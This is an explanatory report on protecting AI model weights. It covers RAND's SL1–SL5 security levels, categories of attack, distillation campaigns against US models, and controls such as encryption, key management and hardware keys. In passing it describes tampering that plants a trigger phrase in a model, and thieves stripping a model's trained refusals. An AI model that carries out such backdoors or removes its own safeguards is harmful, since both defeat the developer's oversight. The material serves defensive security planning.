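# Security maturity and access controls for AI model weights

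## What are model weights, and what does it take to control access to them?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that encode its abilities. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, turns text into long lists of numbers, then uses the weights to multiply and add to them through many layers. The weights start out roughly random. Training adjusts them in a vast number of small steps until the model predicts text well, and further training teaches it to answer questions, write code and refuse certain requests. The developer then stores the trained weights as a set of files. Anyone with those files, the code that describes how the layers fit together, and enough computing power can run the model.

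Protecting model weights means controlling who can access the files that store them. Most of the methods come from ordinary information security, but weights are unusual because a single set of files represents an investment of $100 million or more and is used every day by large numbers of people, almost none of whom need to see the files. RAND (2024), a study by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation, drew on interviews with about thirty security and AI experts to identify how attackers might steal weights and what would stop them. It also proposed five security levels, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states.

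A closed-weight model, such as Anthropic's Claude models, is one whose weights stay with the developer and partners it chooses. An open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, is one whose weights anyone may download. Some open-weight models are also open source, a term that CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reserves for models whose source code is public. RAND points out that guarding any particular copy of a model's weights is pointless once the developer has published them, so access control matters mainly for closed-weight models.

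### A large file that is cheap to use

RAND estimated that frontier models, the most capable of their time, were terabytes in size and expected them to grow. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, takes up two terabytes. A fast data-centre link of 10 gigabits per second could transfer it in about 27 minutes. Size helps the defender because such a large transfer stands out and takes a long time over a slow connection.

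The size of a model's weights makes them harder to steal, but by less than the raw figure suggests. Models still work decently with each weight rounded to 4 bits, so a thief could leave three quarters of the data behind. Many models also consist of separate sub-networks, or "experts", only some of which process any given word, and RAND thought that even a quarter of such a model's weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. RAND advised defenders to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the space the weights occupy in memory.

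To use the files, a thief needs two more things. The first is computing power for inference, which means running the trained model. RAND estimated in 2024 that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or part of one. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. At RAND's rate, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A model this large needs several specialised chips working together, a fixed cost that the price per token doesn't show, but such machines can be rented.

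The other requirement is the architecture: how many layers the model has, how wide they are, and how they connect. RAND considered this harder to protect than the weights, because an engineer can memorize it, many employees need to know it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. So neither requirement is much of a barrier, which is a large part of why defenders concentrate on the weights. The weights are bulky, and most uses of a model do not require anyone to read them.

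The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. It can act when customers abuse a closed model because every request passes through machines it controls or supervises. According to CBS News, for example, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had misused Claude. When a stolen copy runs on someone else's hardware, the developer has no requests to inspect and no account to close. Changing a password makes a stolen one useless because systems stop accepting it, but stolen weights don't need another system to accept them. The developer cannot count the copies either, because copying a file doesn't change the original.

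A model's safeguards can't be relied on to prevent misuse once its weights are stolen. Some, such as filters on what customers type, run on the developer's servers and don't apply to a stolen copy. Others, such as trained refusals, are part of the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could remove them and redistribute an unconstrained version at scale.

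### Theft, misuse, distillation and tampering

Security specialists classify harms to information by which of three properties they violate. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the information, integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission, and availability means that people entitled to use it can do so when they need to. Theft of weights violates confidentiality. Discussions of weight theft often include three other kinds of harm, which call for different defences.

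Misuse through the normal interface, however severe, does not by itself expose or change the weights. If someone persuades a chatbot to help with a weapon, none of the three properties has failed. The failure lies in the model's training to refuse or in the developer's monitoring of its accounts. RAND's study does not cover this problem. Theft does make misuse easier, because it removes every limit on how the model can be used.

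Distillation is the training of a new model to imitate another model's outputs. The copyist sends the original model many questions and trains the new one on the answers, which copies abilities without taking the weights. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reported a claim by the security firm Xint about a flaw in OpenAI's "compaction" process, which condenses long exchanges. According to Xint, the flaw let researchers move reasoning traces, the model's intermediate working, from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. Distillation fits poorly into the three-part scheme because the weights file stays confidential while much of what made it valuable leaks. RAND nevertheless counted it as a way of attacking weights, because the attacker may end up with a model that works nearly as well.

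RAND also described a rarer attack, model extraction, which tries to calculate the actual weights from the model's answers. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had already used ordinary customer access to recover the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models, a small part of each model that translates between tokens and the numbers it works on. RAND's experts disagreed about whether anyone could get the rest this way, with answers ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

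Tampering is a failure of integrity. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a catalogue of security measures, lists degraded performance and targeted attacks among the results of altered weights. An intruder might train a model further so that it behaves normally until its input contains a certain phrase. This requires write access to the file but may not require copying anything out, so a control that detects large outgoing transfers would not detect it. Comparing each file with a recorded fingerprint of the approved version would reveal the change, unless the intruder can also alter the record.

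Availability matters here mostly because it constrains the defender. Weights would be safest on a machine with no connection to anything, but customers expect answers over the internet at any hour. RAND noted that this limits how far a company can isolate a commercial model.

### Five settings

RAND considered five environments in which weights need protection: training, research, internal deployment, deployment through a public API, and on-premises deployment. It mostly did not specify who handles the weights in each, and the answer depends on whether "handling" refers to people or programs.

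During training, a program writes and continually rewrites the weights. It also saves checkpoints, snapshots from which a run can resume after a crash. The engineers who run the job and the storage administrators can usually access these checkpoints, which tend to be kept after they are no longer needed. RAND listed such leftover checkpoints among the extra copies that a company may have forgotten or may guard less carefully than the main one.

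Research gives people the most direct access to the weights. RAND considered research on large trained models, especially fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a narrower set of data), but not experiments on small models. Researchers want to try things nobody planned for, and the easiest way to allow that is to give them a copy of the weights on their own server. This increases both the number of copies and the number of people with access.

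In internal deployment, employees use the model for their own work by typing requests and reading replies, and only the serving software reads the weights. The small group of engineers who maintain that software could, in an ordinary set-up, access the weight files. A public API (application programming interface), through which customers' software sends requests to the model, works the same way, except that the users are outsiders. They receive text and sometimes the probabilities the model assigned to each token, and some can order fine-tuning on their own data. All of this gives them indirect contact with the weights and more material for distillation or extraction. If the servers belong to a cloud provider, its staff also have physical access to them.

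In an on-premises deployment, a separate organisation runs the model on machines that its own administrators control. They can do whatever the hardware and software allow with the weight files, and the developer's internal access rules no longer bind anyone there.

### An engineer asks for access

To illustrate the basic terms of access control, suppose an engineer at an AI developer wants to fine-tune a model on legal documents.

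She first has to show who she is, which is called authentication. A password alone is weak, and adding a code sent by text message helps only somewhat. RAND cited a phishing service, sold for $400 a month, that could get past such second factors. It therefore recommended physical security keys, which are small devices that an employee plugs in or taps.

The next step is authorisation, which determines whether the person, now identified, may do what they have asked to do. Companies usually assign permissions by role, so a member of the fine-tuning team may start certain jobs and a recruiter may not. Each role's permissions should follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each person and program the narrowest permission that still lets the work go ahead. For the engineer, this might mean permission to start training jobs on one model for two weeks, with no right to download the result.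 She doesn't need a copy of the weights to fine-tune the model, because the training job reads them and she only has to supply the documents and check whether the model improved.

Logging records which account reached the weights, when, and through which program. RAND asked, from its second security level upwards, for logs that the system can add to but nobody can edit, so that intruders cannot erase their traces. Logs do not prevent anything on their own, so somebody has to review them.

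Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it. Encryption at rest protects the weights in storage, so a thief who steals the disk can't read them. Encryption in transit protects them on the way to the machines that will use them. Encryption in use, which protects them during computation, is the hardest of the three because chips cannot normally calculate with scrambled numbers. The server therefore unscrambles the weights into its memory, where anyone who controls the machine could copy them. Confidential computing addresses this with hardware that keeps data unreadable even to the machine's operator. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the next step, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production.

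Encryption also means that developers must protect a key as well as terabytes of weights. The key is only 256 bits, or 32 bytes, so it can leak through side channels, such as the faint radio signals computers give off or changes in their power use. RAND noted that many experts thought it infeasible to leak whole models this way because these channels carry so little data.

If an attacker takes over the engineer's laptop after she has logged in, authentication has already succeeded. The attacker inherits her authorisation, the system decrypts whatever it would have decrypted for her, and the log records the attacker's actions under her name. Least privilege is then the main remaining protection, because the attacker can do only what she was permitted to do. Much the same is true if the engineer herself is the thief.

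### The public record

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although AI companies had reported other breaches. But RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly (Meta's in 2023 and Mistral's in early 2024).

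Press coverage from autumn 2026 reports further security failures but no confirmed theft of weights. In October, US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* describes the case and reports staff complaints that anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many of its projects. Someone stealing weights would also want such details, including the model's architecture. *AI #192*, a late-October log by the commentator thezvi, mentions that security testers got into Anthropic's internal Slack messages through flaws in third-party software. The December 2025 finding probably still holds, but on thinner evidence, since these sources are news stories and a blogger's digest rather than a systematic survey.

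The lack of other publicly known thefts is some evidence that careless or boastful thieves have not taken model weights, but it tells us very little about patient states, because the public record would look much the same whether or not they had. Both leaks became known because someone posted the model online. A state that wanted a rival's model for its own use would have every reason to keep quiet, and the victim might not notice, since its files would all still be in place. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. RAND also cited a finding on zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. The median time between an attacker discovering one and an outsider discovering it was five years. If that figure applied to AI companies, a flaw first used against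 one in 2023 would typically come to light in 2028.

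## What do the five security levels measure, and what does each require?

A clean public record is such weak evidence of security that comparing how well companies protect their weights requires another measure. The field has mostly settled on a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, from RAND's 2024 study. A system's level depends on the strongest class of attacker it can likely stop. An SL1 system can likely stop amateurs, and an SL3 system can likely stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. An SL5 system could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

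Each level has a definition, which names the attacker, and a benchmark, which lists the minimum measures that RAND thought a system would need to stop that attacker. A company could adopt every measure in the SL3 benchmark and still lose its weights to a criminal gang because it carried one out badly, while another might keep the gang out with measures that aren't on the list. A claim that a developer is "at SL3" could therefore mean that it has adopted the listed measures or that it can stop the attacker, and the first is much easier to check.

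The label can confuse people from other parts of the security industry, because ISA/IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, also has numbered security levels. Those levels stop at SL4 and are unrelated to RAND's.

RAND wanted fixed levels because two AI developers could follow the same flexible framework and end up with very different ideas of what "secure" means. General frameworks, such as the Cybersecurity Framework from the US standards agency NIST, had moved towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. RAND considered this reasonable for a company that mainly risks its own money, but other people would bear much of the harm if an AI developer lost a dangerous model. Several developers had also published voluntary policies that promised stronger security for more capable models. These often named the attackers to keep out but had no concrete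 plan for doing it, so RAND offered its benchmarks as a rough blueprint. It also acknowledged that a company may work through a fixed list and neglect the problems peculiar to its own systems.

### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security roles. The others were six government specialists in national security, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. The company staff had knowledge RAND could hardly have got elsewhere, but because the scale describes companies like theirs, they also had an interest in how much security would count as enough.

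RAND first sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and each security level corresponds to the class with the same number. The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so an intelligence agency might run a standard operation (OC4) against one company and a top-priority operation (OC5) against another. Each class includes all the abilities of the classes below it. RAND presented this single scale as a deliberate simplification. Real attackers are harder to rank because they differ in money, skill, staff, infrastructure and the access they already have.

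The simplification is clearest in OC3, which includes world-renowned hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations and individual disgruntled employees. RAND grouped them because stopping any of them takes a similar investment. The measures required only partly overlap, so the SL3 benchmark includes everything needed to stop each of them.

RAND then listed the attack vectors, the routes by which an attacker can get closer to the weights. It included a route if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported uses that were not public. The list has 38 vectors in nine categories.

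| Category | Vectors | A case that RAND cites |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | The LastPass breach began with a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer. The fix was over two years old. |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | An attacker got into Uber in 2022 with messages tailored to deceive its staff. |
| Undermining the access control system itself | 4 | The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG and weakened the encryption in its devices. |
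| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | A Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB device holding security plans in the street. |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | A graphics-chip flaw, public since January 2024, let a malicious program read memory that might hold weights. |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Over 15 years, 17 malware frameworks used USB devices to reach computers cut off from the internet. |
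| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Attackers posing as overnight janitors put keystroke recorders on computers at a London bank. |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Attackers reached the retailer Target through its heating and ventilation contractor. |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. |

RAND then scored the feasibility of each of the 38 vectors for each of the five classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is a rough estimate of how likely a single operation of that class is to succeed with that kind of attack against an average technology company with SL1 defences. If an attack consists of defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the company had it. The estimate accounts for whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and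 whether the attacker would find it worth the cost and the risk of being caught. If a class contains very different actors, the score is for the one best at that attack.

A score therefore differs from the probability of losing the weights. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker meaningfully closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. The score also covers only one operation, and a valuable target attracts many. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, 20 attempts would give about a 64 percent chance that at least one succeeded.

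The scores are also less certain than a table of whole numbers suggests. Some experts gave numbers, and others gave ranges or comments, so RAND looked for a conceptual "center of mass" of their opinions. It set aside any claim that known cases contradicted. In later rounds it showed the experts its tentative scores, encouraged them to focus on those they thought wrong, and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, so the absence of objections to a score may not mean they agreed with it.

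Finally, RAND used the scores to assign each defence to the lowest security level whose attacker class scores above 1 on the vector that the defence blocks. If a vector scored 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5 for OC1 to OC5, for example, its countermeasure would go into SL3. A score of only 2 out of 5 is enough to make a defence a requirement, which partly explains why the benchmarks are so long.

RAND relied more on structured expert judgement than on mechanical use of the rule, because measures interact and some, such as backups in case another defence fails, don't address any single attack vector. It settled these cases by consulting the experts repeatedly and adjusting the lists where they objected.

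### Software flaws, from SL1 to SL5

For example, attackers at every level exploit software flaws to run unauthorised code, but they differ in which flaws they can get.

An amateur mostly has to rely on flaws that the software's maker has already fixed, and hope that the victim hasn't installed the fix. Free and commercial toolkits such as Metasploit let people with very little expertise test a system for many known flaws. Companies can defend against this by installing updates quickly. At SL1, RAND asked them to update their devices within two weeks, or within a month where an update is difficult or risky. At SL2, the limit is seven days for personal devices and 21 days for production systems, and a device that misses the deadline loses its access.

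Updates don't help against a zero-day, because no fix exists yet. Zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million each, depending on the platform, so a well-funded criminal group could buy one. At SL3, RAND advised companies to assume that the attacker has a zero-day or some other unexpected advantage. The company should then keep as little code as possible in contact with the weights, so that there are fewer places where a flaw could occur, and use two independent layers of security, so that breaking one doesn't give access to the weights.

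RAND treated direct access to zero-days *at scale* as a separate attack vector. It associated this vector with capable states, which can use the law to collect flaws that other people find. China, for example, requires people who discover a zero-day to report it to the state before they tell the product's maker. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose the flaws it knows of or keep them for its own use. RAND argued that an attacker with 50 zero-days poses a different kind of problem from an attacker with two, because it can break the monitoring software as well as the system being monitored, and then go through the next layer. The response therefore appears at SL4, the first level that has to withstand leading state operations. The SL4 benchmark requires four independent layers, partly because these attackers have access to large numbers of zero-days. It also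 moves critical protections from software into hardware and calls for a security team that can find zero-days itself. SL5 requires eight layers and a proactive search for crucial flaws.

Simple arithmetic shows why RAND relied so heavily on layers. Suppose an attacker has an even chance of getting through any one layer, and getting through one doesn't help with the others. The attacker then defeats two layers one time in four, four layers one time in 16, and eight layers one time in 256. But it is hard to make layers independent in a real company. If a single administrator can switch off all eight, or all eight run on an operating system with the same flaw, the protection is much closer to that of one layer.

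### What each level requires

The table gives a few of the measures that distinguish each level, out of the dozens in RAND's benchmarks.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Some measures that set it apart | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted "spray and pray" attacks (OC1) | Access restrictions and logs; multifactor login; regular updates | None specified |
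| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks (OC2) | Weights on servers only; hardware security keys; tracking of copies; outside security reviews | None specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Copy-resistant interfaces to the weights; multi-party authorisation; insider threat programme | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Isolated storage; hardware limits on output; confidential computing | 4 |
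| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | Completely isolated network; protection equivalent to that for top-secret material; strict limits on suppliers | 8 |

A company gets most of **SL1** by using modern devices and a reputable cloud provider. The weights have 128-bit encryption on a best-effort basis, and employees are trusted to keep sensitive files on company systems. The security team may be one person. RAND advised companies at SL1 to buy standard security products and leave them largely unmodified, because a small team that builds its own is more likely to introduce flaws than to remove them. RAND considered SL1 insufficient to protect reliably against any but the most trivial attackers.

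**SL2** requires a company to apply ordinary good practice everywhere. The weights may no longer be kept on anyone's laptop and must stay on servers with 256-bit encryption. The company must also either prevent stray copies or regularly search its network for them. RAND considered this centralisation critical because many later measures depend on it. A company can't limit access to copies it doesn't know about. SL2 is also the first level to require outside security reviews and rewards for people who report flaws.

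SL2's list of attackers does not include insiders, although RAND described them as one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could fully meet the SL2 definition and still have no reliable defence against an engineer who takes the weights to a competitor.

**SL3** protects against insiders like that engineer. Fewer people can access the weights, and they do so through software that makes the weights hard to copy. Sensitive actions can require multi-party authorisation, meaning that at least two people must approve them before the system carries them out. The same measures help against outsiders who have stolen an employee's login, because the system treats them as insiders. The company also sets up decoys to expose intruders and pays an elite outside team, with access to its designs and code, to attack its systems. Supplier checks become much broader at this level, and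 RAND explicitly includes air-conditioning suppliers. The attackers who breached Target got in through an air-conditioning contractor.

At **SL4** the company stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware wherever a failure would expose the weights. For example, hardware has to enforce the limit on how fast data can leave the weight storage, because an attacker who controls the software could change a software limit. Confidential computing protects the weights while the model runs. Some of these measures may require changes to how data centres are set up.

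The demands on staff and management grow as well. The company bans unauthorised devices, occasionally tests employees' integrity, vets its investors, and repeatedly tries to steal its own weights to test its defences. It also lets the security team refuse compromises that other parts of the business ask for. RAND expected these measures to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than those at earlier levels, and they were some of the most controversial among its experts.

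RAND defines **SL5** more cautiously than the other levels. SL1 to SL4 are defined by what a system "can likely thwart", but an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. Except for copies used in production, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, under rules that would stop even an authorised person from taking large amounts of data out of the room. Nobody enters the room unsupervised. Hardware and software come from the company itself or an extremely reliable source. The model takes the same time to answer every request, so variations in speed can't leak information.

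Security also takes priority over keeping the service running. If a critical fault appears in the isolated network, staff may not plug in an outside device to diagnose it. RAND was concerned that an attacker could break an important service on purpose and wait for hurried staff to connect such a device. Even careful isolation is imperfect. Many secret government networks run automatic tests for unwanted contact with the internet, and one of RAND's experts put the number of such contacts at about 300 a year.

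RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It did not think standard products and practices could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It left out measures that would need novel research, so the obstacle was mainly engineering. Some of that engineering could still take years and would likely require help from the national security community. Models in production were the hardest to secure because customers need a connection to them. RAND recommended developing special hardware that would hold the weights and allow only the narrow exchanges needed to run the model. By 2026 a separate SL5 Standard had begun to specify the level in more detail.

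### Why a company can't skip levels or average them

Every benchmark from SL2 upwards requires all the measures from the levels below because of how RAND defined the attackers. A state can do everything an amateur can, and will often prefer to, because using a rare zero-day risks revealing it, whereas a phishing email takes few resources. Isolating weight storage makes sophisticated attacks harder, but a company that lets employees log in with weak passwords is still open to simple ones.

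RAND generally advised companies to put mature versions of one level's measures in place before spending heavily on the next. The exception is a company that needs to climb several levels within a few years. It may have to start on new buildings and specialised hardware while it's still finishing the basics, because both take a long time.

Much the same reasoning applies across the nine categories of attack. Strong protection against malicious code doesn't make up for weak protection against burglary or bribery, because these can be separate routes to the same files. A company's overall level is therefore close to the level of its least protected complete route, and an average across routes would be misleading. For example, if a company meets the SL4 benchmark on its main servers but a researcher has left an old copy of the weights on a forgotten machine with SL1 protection, an attacker who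 finds that machine only has to get past the SL1 protection.

This weakest-link view has a limit, because many vectors are only one step in an attack. Someone who tricks an employee into revealing a password may still have to get past an approval rule and a limit on outgoing data, so strong defenses at those later points still help. RAND scores each vector in isolation, so its scores don't reflect how well an attacker would combine them.

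The scores do show which vectors matter only to companies that want protection from states. Eight of the 38 vectors score 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. RAND thought that many companies might not be considering these, and wholesale access to zero-days is probably one of the eight. A company can leave out measures that address only these vectors if it is aiming for SL3, but not if it is aiming for SL4 or SL5. Since the eight make up only about a fifth of the list, states seem to differ from criminal gangs more in their ability to use familiar methods reliably, in large numbers and in combination than in their access to exotic ones.

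### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed on the contents of SL1 and SL2. They differed modestly on SL3. Some wanted the level slightly higher or lower, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures.

Experts disagreed more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some believed that the SL3 benchmark was already enough to stop every attacker, which would make the costly measures above it largely wasted. Others claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder a top-priority state operation, which would make SL5 unattainable. RAND's benchmarks fall between these views, but that doesn't make them right. Experience is unlikely to settle the disagreement soon, because such operations are rare and secret.

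Experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless a company cut the number aggressively, perhaps to the low tens. Others replied that such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggested that better interfaces could ease the conflict, since researchers who can run and modify a model but not copy it pose less of a risk. Experts disagreed even more heatedly about limiting the rate at which data can leave the system. Supporters considered these limits an incredibly useful form of prevention that would barely affect legitimate work. Critics thought they would severely harm legitimate work and wouldn't stop thieves.

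The experts found it easier to agree on which measures belonged in a benchmark than on which ones contributed most to security. A company that has implemented, for example, four fifths of SL4 therefore cannot tell from the benchmark whether the missing measures hardly matter or include one that all the others depend on. The experts did agree overwhelmingly on the importance of confidential computing and of modern, well-implemented security infrastructure, which lets a security team monitor its systems and put other measures in place.

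Experts also agreed more about attacks by OC1 to OC3 than about attacks by states, and more about ordinary digital attacks than about spying, physical intrusion and tampering with suppliers. Side-channel attacks were particularly contentious. Most experts agreed that they didn't know how feasible the AI-specific attacks were, and that insiders were a significant source of risk.

RAND thought its assessments could well be too optimistic about defence. It assumed that there were attacks its experts had never heard of, and noted that people often misjudge the cost of known ones. An exploit for a web browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has it pays very little to use it again. RAND also assumed for most of its analysis that the state attacker was foreign and wanted to stay hidden. A company would find it significantly harder to defend itself if its own country's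 intelligence services were willing to use state power against it.

The scores are also dated, because they describe what attackers could do in 2024. RAND expected AI tools to help with many kinds of attack, including, early on, phishing messages tailored to their targets. Where AI tools have since helped attackers, a defence that the rule placed at SL3 might now belong at SL2.

RAND wrote that its benchmarks "represent neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and that they should inform a security team's decisions rather than replace them. RAND also did not specify which level any given model needs. A government or developer can use the scale to work out what protection against a certain attacker would probably require, but still has to decide whether that protection is worth the expense.

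### What a scale for weights leaves out

A developer can lose much of its advantage without losing its weights if a competitor obtains its algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. RAND's study mentioned this problem but left most of it outside its scope. In July 2026 RAND published a companion study on it, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). According to the companion study's summary, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the same computer achieves nearly three times as much after a year. A competitor who obtained several years of such insights could skip much of the work of finding them.

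Insights are much harder to contain than weights. Weights are huge files that a company can keep on a few servers, so a cap on outgoing data is one of the stronger defences for them. The cap is almost useless for protecting an important insight, which may fit in a few lines of code or a short conversation. The insight may also be in design documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it.

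The companion study keeps the five classes of attacker from 2024 and adds five parallel "insight security levels", ISL1 to ISL5. It identifies 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories. Participants rated human intelligence gathering and weaknesses in a company's own staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for all five classes, which doesn't fit a scale based on attacker capability. Stealing a well-guarded file takes skill that amateurs don't have, but anyone might overhear an employee say too much at a conference, so staff habits matter more for that kind of leak than the attacker's resources do.

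The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people or systems hold a complete insight. ISL1 and ISL2 consist mostly of normal good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, separated networks and a programme to detect insider threats. At ISL4 and ISL5, a company may need shielded facilities, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expected these higher levels to interfere with daily work more than the corresponding levels for weights, because researchers need to discuss ideas but most can work without direct access to the weights.

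The two scales are linked, but a company need not be at the same level on both. Protecting an insight requires suitably protecting any model that uses it, because someone with the weights may be able to work out how the developer built the model. Protecting weights depends less on protecting insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its insights because it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. Such a company could accurately describe its weights as SL4 and still have little protection against a spy who wants to know how it trains its models.

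Isolating the weights does little to prevent distillation, because someone copying the model this way needs only the answers that the developer sells. The benchmarks include some defences against it, such as SL3's limit on how many requests a customer can make with the same credentials, but RAND warned that its AI-specific defences were less reliable than most of the others.

By 2026 US officials were treating distillation as a matter of national security. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to copy American models, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. The National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued a formal warning on 8 September, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting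 US Models*.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the warning from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and reached the models through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. The agencies also claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, some of a closed-weight model's abilities are now in weights that anyone can download, and copying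 those abilities did not require stealing the model's weights.

The agencies write that DeepSeek drew on a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. That can't be right exactly as written, because their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after that period had ended and months after R1 came out. They may have been thinking of later updates to DeepSeek's models. The agencies also go beyond their figures when they call distillation the "core" of the six companies' strategy. Billions of tokens is a small amount next to the trillions used to train a large model. A small set of well-chosen reasoning examples can have a large effect, but the number of tokens doesn't measure that effect.

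The developers' own figures make the basic pattern more credible. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could easily reach, so limits on each account seem to be a weak defence. The agencies therefore recommended that developers, cloud platforms and resellers share information to spot campaigns spread across many accounts and services.

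They also recommended subtly changing the answers given to suspected copyists. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists options such as giving less detailed reasoning, introducing stylistic inconsistencies, and switching the user to a weaker model without notice. One warning sign is steady use around the clock, but a legitimate business running automated software would show much the same pattern. If the developer mistook that business for a copyist, it would unknowingly pay for deliberately worse answers.

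## How do access controls on weights work?

Access controls are the main defence against someone copying a model's weights, though they do little against distillation. Every control has gaps, which determine what other controls a company needs. For example, encryption no longer helps once a program has decrypted the file, and requiring two people to approve each new copy doesn't protect an old copy that the company has forgotten.

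### Counting the copies

A company first has to list every copy of its weights, the person responsible for each copy and the programs that use it. It then moves the weights into a few central stores and deletes all other copies. RAND accepted separate copies for training, research and production, but wanted to stop employees from making others on their own. The weights should never be stored as an ordinary file on an ordinary disk, because anyone who can read such a file can copy it with a single command. The central stores should also run on machines that do nothing else, so that a flaw in an unrelated program doesn't expose the weights.

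Sometimes a company needs another complete copy of the weights, for instance to open a new data centre. Under RAND's proposal, several people have to approve that particular copy, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. The system then makes the approved number of copies, keeps them under the same access controls as the original, and records what it did.

An inventory of model weights goes out of date as soon as someone makes a copy without recording it. Searching the network for a weight file's fingerprint finds only exact copies, because changing a single byte changes the fingerprint. A good search therefore also looks for very large files that nobody can explain.

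An inventory of model weights has to cover more than the models that customers use. RAND's catalogue of security measures, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, recommends a central inventory of production models, which would miss leftover training checkpoints and research copies. The catalogue also recommends regular backups of the weights and lists theft among the threats they reduce. Listing theft seems wrong, because backups protect a company against losing its weights but also create more copies to guard.

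### Encryption and its keys

Once the weights are in a few central stores, the company encrypts each file with a random 256-bit key and keeps that key in a key management system, a separate service that stores keys and controls access to them. When a training job needs the weights, it fetches the encrypted file, identifies itself to the key management system, and requests the key. The system checks the job's permissions, logs the request, and either releases the key or refuses.

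If the weights are encrypted, a storage administrator who can read every file but has no right to the key gets only scrambled data. RAND wanted the keys to require their own authentication so that a mistake in the ordinary file permissions would not be enough to expose the weights. But if the same administrator manages both the storage and the keys, an attacker who takes over that account gets both.

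Companies usually keep some way to recover a lost encryption key. RAND's strictest benchmark forbids this because an attacker could use it too. If a company follows this rule and loses a key, it permanently loses the copy of the weights encrypted with that key, so it needs at least one other copy encrypted with a different key.

### Logging in with a hardware key

The key management system has to verify the identity of anyone requesting access. Hardware security keys help because they resist phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into entering their login details on a fake page.

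When an engineer registers her security key, the device creates two linked numbers, keeps one secret and gives the other to the company's server. At each login, the server sends a new random challenge. She taps the device, which uses the secret number to sign the challenge and the address of the site she is visiting. If she is on a fake page, the signature covers the wrong address and the real server rejects it. An attacker can't steal a reusable password or code, because the secret number never leaves the device.

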